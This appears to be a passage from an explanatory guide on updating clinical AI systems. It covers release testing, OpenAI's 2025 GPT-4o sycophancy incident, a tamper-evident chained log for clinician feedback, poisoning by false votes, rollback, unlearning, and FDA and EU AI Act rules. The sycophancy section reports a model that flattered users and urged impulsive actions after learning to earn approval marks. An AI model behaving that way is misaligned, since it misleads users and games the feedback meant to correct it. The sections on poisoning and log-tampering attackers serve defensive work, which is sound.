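In two weeks the X-ray reader processes about 3,100 films. If the two models disagree on 3% of them, a radiologist would have about 90 films to judge, without knowing which model gave which answer. This would take an afternoon or two and would quickly expose a fault that affects many patients. It would do little to reveal a fault in reading scarred lungs, because the network would expect only about three pneumonias in that group during the two weeks, and the candidate would miss only one that the current model catches.

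A silent run works less well for the drug-advice assistant. A doctor's second question depends on the answer to her first, so a silent run can test the candidate fairly only on the opening question. Pharmacists could review the opening answers where the recommendation has changed, for example from "recheck the kidneys" to "restart tonight".

Staged release shows how clinicians respond to the new model, which silent running does not. It is a weak test for rare faults, because sending 5% of films to the new model for two weeks covers only about 150 films. Its main benefit is that a bad update reaches fewer patients before someone finds the problem. The network should assign patients rather than films to the new model, so that a radiologist comparing a patient's Monday and Thursday films knows that a change in the model's reading comes from the lungs and not the software.

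### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests.

OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. It also changed the model's memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' marks probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

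Before release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of skills and behaviour, with generally good results. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The measures in that test included thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up marks is likely to do well on a test that counts them, even if people gave some of the marks for flattery, so the A/B test was hardly an independent check.

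OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their doubts against the positive test results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation), and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the incident.

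OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolates the effect of users' marks. It mentioned no attacker, and the users may all have been sincere. The marks were corrupted only in the sense that people rewarded answers a careful judge would have marked down.

If training on ward doctors' ratings makes the drug-advice assistant more agreeable, the change will look like an improvement in a release test that also relies on ratings. Checking its answers against reference answers written by pharmacists wouldn't depend on whether doctors were pleased. Some reference questions should contain a wrong assumption, to test whether the assistant corrects it.

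The pharmacists who try out each candidate model should also be able to block its release. After the incident, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems on the basis of testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. Testers will sometimes block a good update on a hunch, but the network can keep using last quarter's model for a few more weeks while someone investigates.

### Who might rewrite the record

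Tracing the cause of a bad update requires a record of the feedback that went into it, but some people have reasons to alter that record. A doctor might change the entry that led to a wrong treatment. A software company might change the record of its recommendation after a patient is harmed, so that the doctor takes the blame. *A tamper-proof audit and control system for the doctor in the loop* (Kieseberg, Malle and colleagues, 2016) describes a database log that exposes such changes.

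They consider attackers with different kinds of access:

| Attacker | Access | What the attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | An ordinary account | Overwrite a wrong entry after the event |
| Data provider, such as the operator of the analysis software | An account and stored programs | Replace a wrong result, or run the analysis again to hide it |
| Database administrator | All records and the logging settings | Change any record and undo the log |
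| File system administrator | The database's files on the disk | Change records without going through the database software |

The two administrators may work together, but neither has full control of the server (root privileges). The log makes a changed record visible to an outsider who checks, but it can't prevent the change, despite the word "tamper-proof" in the title.

### How the chained log works

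The log depends on a hash function, written H, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the text. For each entry i, the database software calculates a string that Kieseberg and colleagues call a witness:

w_i = H(w_(i−1) || D_i || t_i || M_i || r_i).

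The sign || means joining pieces of text end to end. D_i is the entry, t_i is the time, M_i identifies the user, and w_(i−1) is the witness of the previous entry. The last term, r_i, comes from a secret sequence of random-looking numbers. An independent third party chooses the seed, the starting number from which a generator calculates all the others. The first witness, w_0, is the hash of r_0.

Suppose three doctors rate the same pair of answers about metformin. The witnesses here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

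| Entry | Time | User | Recorded preference | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | Doctor 12 | Recheck the kidneys | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:40 | Doctor 31 | Recheck the kidneys | b05a |
| 3 | 10:15 | Doctor 8 | Restart tonight | 44d9 |

The witness 44d9 depends on b05a, which depends on 7c1e. That night, a database administrator changes entry 2 to "Restart tonight". To check the log, the third party starts from an old backup it trusts, replays the entries in order, and recalculates each witness from its own copy of the secret sequence. Entry 1 gives 7c1e, which matches the log. Entry 2 now gives, say, 91f3 instead of b05a, so the third party knows where the tampering began. It then compares the rebuilt database with the live one, bit by bit, which reveals any changes made directly to the files.

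If the scheme used no secret numbers, the administrator could calculate new witnesses for the altered entry 2 and then entry 3, and leave a chain that looked intact. She can't do this if she doesn't know r_2 and r_3. Deleting entry 2 fails too, because the third party would then combine entry 3 with the wrong secret number.

*Witnesses for the Doctor in the Loop*, published by Kieseberg, Schantl and colleagues in 2015, described an earlier version of the design that left out the user's identity. Adding it allows for many doctors who share a database. None of them, alone or together, should be able to hide a change, enter one in a colleague's name or alter the order of events. This works only if every doctor has a separate account. If Doctor 31 forgets to log out and someone else votes from her workstation, the log will record that vote under her name.

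The basic method requires changes to the database software, which is possible with open-source products such as MySQL, but many hospitals buy closed products. For these, Kieseberg and colleagues propose copying the stream of changes to a second database that the third party controls, and chaining fixed-size blocks of that stream. The copy is harder to tamper with, but the third party then needs the licences and trained staff to run a full database.

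### Where the log gives no protection

Kieseberg and colleagues assume that what a doctor enters is true at the time of entry. The log protects entries from later changes, so it would also preserve the ward doctor's 25 false votes. It defends against the people in the threat table who can edit stored feedback, but not against most of those who supply it.

It also assumes that the third party is independent. In practice, a hospital might employ the doctors, own the database and run the checks. Kieseberg and colleagues call this overlap the main limitation of their architecture, and they recommend a strict separation of duties and an external checker.

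An attacker with root privileges can defeat the log. She could record the secret numbers as the server generates them and later rebuild the chain, or replace the hash function with a weak one. This is a serious gap for the hospital network because a vendor that hosts the feedback on its own servers probably has those privileges, along with the largest attack budget. The network could narrow the gap by sending the latest witness to its partner hospital every evening. A vendor that rewrote last month's votes could still produce a consistent chain, but its witnesses would not match the ones the partner had kept.

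A file system administrator could insert false records, wait until a model had trained on them, and remove them before the next check. Kieseberg and colleagues suggest checking often and at random times. The network should also check the data immediately before each training run and save a copy of the exact data the run uses.

The 2016 paper argues that the design is secure against each type of attacker it considers, but leaves a working prototype to future work. Earlier research had shown that the underlying chain could run in MySQL. The paper leaves open how much a log like this would slow down a busy hospital's database or annoy its staff.

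### Finding what a bad vote touched

Suppose a pharmacist notices in November that the drug-advice assistant tells doctors to restart metformin without checking kidney function. The log shows that one ward doctor cast 25 votes for that answer between April and June. The saved lists of training data show that the June update used these votes and that the September update started from the June model. The March model is therefore the latest one not trained on those votes.

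While staff investigate, the network can add a fixed rule that sends metformin questions to a pharmacist, much as OpenAI changed the system prompt before it restored the old model. It can then return to the March version, which is fast if the old model is still on the server and staff have practised the switch. But the March model lacks everything the assistant has learned since then from 20,000 honest or mostly honest pairs, perhaps including a new warning about another drug. A rollback is also a change of model, so pharmacists should check for such losses before the switch.

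For the longer-term repair, the developers retrain from the March model on the later feedback, leaving out the 25 false votes. With DPO, they have to repeat two updates. With RLHF, they also have to retrain the reward model.

Removing those 25 votes may not be enough. From July to November, doctors were rating the corrupted model's answers, and some doctors probably accepted its advice. Their votes for restarting metformin were honest, and no pattern in the log would mark them as suspicious. The network could remove all metformin votes from that period, or ask a pharmacist who hasn't seen the assistant's answers to judge the cases again.

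The same records help the network find patients who may have been harmed. Staff can list every conversation the assistant has had about metformin since the June update. They can also run a repaired version of the X-ray reader on the films from the affected months and have a radiologist review those where its answer differs from the original. This requires stored films and a record of which model version read each one.

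### The limits of unlearning

Retraining a large model can be slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the effect of particular training items from a finished model, which they call machine unlearning. Unlearning succeeds only if the resulting model behaves like one that was never trained on those items.

One approach estimates how each bad vote changed the model's parameters and adjusts them in the opposite direction, using the same kind of calculation as the influence functions that help screen ratings. The estimate assumes that removing a vote makes only a small difference and that the training loss has a simple shape near the finished model. Both assumptions become less accurate as the number of votes grows, and neither holds very well for a large language model. Another approach trains the model further against the false answer. This may suppress "restart tonight"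 for the tested wording but not when a doctor phrases the question differently. It can also damage correct answers to related questions, such as advice on restarting metformin when the kidneys are healthy.

Developers can prepare for exact removal by splitting the training data. If they divide the X-ray reader's films into ten groups, train a separate model on each and average the outputs, they only have to retrain one of the ten models to remove a label. If 25 false labels are spread across the groups at random, they will affect about nine of the models, but if all of one radiologist's labels go into the same group, she can affect only one model and at most a tenth of the average. However, each model learns from only a tenth of the films, and every new film has to go through all ten. This may be acceptable for a small image model, but running ten copies of a language model would be expensive.

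It is also hard to prove that unlearning worked. If the assistant answers a hundred metformin questions correctly, that shows only that the fault has gone from those questions. If the network has found every bad vote, retraining from a clean version gives a stronger guarantee because it doesn't depend on tests. No method of reversing an update corrects the doctors who learned the wrong rule from the assistant, and they may vote for it again next quarter unless someone tells them it is wrong.

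### What the FDA expects

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrains its model every quarter could therefore have to apply every quarter. Congress dealt with this in December 2022 by allowing predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, and once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

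The FDA has published two final editions of its guidance on predetermined change control plans. The current one, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. The 2024 edition, which has the same title, sets out these parts in detail. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan would generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which is illegal.

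Much of the 2024 edition's advice matches the six steps above. Developers should keep test data separate from training data and should generally collect it at other sites. If a retrained model fails the criteria set in advance in the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan, which makes it harder to keep testing until a bad model passes. The questions in an appendix include how the manufacturer will check high-risk groups of patients and whether it has criteria for returning to an earlier version.

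The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the last version and the original. The comparison with the original helps against an attacker who degrades the model gradually. Suppose a plan lets sensitivity fall by up to one percentage point. If the network compared each model only with its predecessor, sensitivity could fall eight points over eight quarterly updates without any model failing a test. A comparison with the original would detect the decline once it passed one point, if the test were large enough to measure it.

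Two of the appendix's questions are directly relevant to corrupted feedback. The first is what controls prevent and identify unauthorized access to the data or manipulation of it, such as "malicious addition or deletion of data". The second is whether mistakes in the reference answers are independent of the model's mistakes or tend to coincide with them. They will coincide if the radiologists who set the reference answers saw the model's output first. For feedback from clinicians, the appendix also asks how many took part, what their qualifications were and how the manufacturer settled disagreements.

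A hypothetical example in the 2024 edition shows how narrow a plan can be. Under its authorized plan, a company can release a retrained version of its intensive-care alarm if the new model reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin. If the model also turns out to predict a patient's decline before it begins, the company needs a new authorization to advertise this.

The FDA will consider plans for software that installs updates automatically, though it notes that they are more complex and suggests fixed limits on how much an automatic update can change the software. A plan should also specify whether updates will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals. If a vendor sells the X-ray reader, the vendor would write the plan, and the network's quarterly retraining would have to fit it. The drug-advice assistant may fall outside these rules, because American law does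 not count some software functions as medical devices.

### What European law will require

Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, addresses both feedback loops and poisoning. If a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, its developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, and take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. A radiologist creates such a loop by accepting the X-ray reader's mistake, which then becomes a training label. It is less clear whether a model that developers retrain by hand each quarter "continues to learn" in the article's sense.

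The article calls for technical measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning attacks, which manipulate the training data. It doesn't prescribe a method, so a manufacturer could choose access controls, screening, a chained log or something else. The general duty in the same paragraph is to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's behaviour. A ward doctor who casts false votes under her own name is an authorised user, so how far the duty extends to her is debatable.

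These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by product-safety law. Cobalt, another law firm, lists medical devices among those products. Under the original schedule, all of the act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027.

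The Commission may limit particular requirements of the act where product law already gives equal protection, so the X-ray reader's manufacturer might have to meet some duties under medical-device rules instead. Systems already on the market in August 2028 will have to comply only if their design changes substantially afterwards. As Cobalt points out, the regulation doesn't define a substantial change, so a manufacturer that retrains its model every quarter can't yet be sure whether an ordinary update would count.
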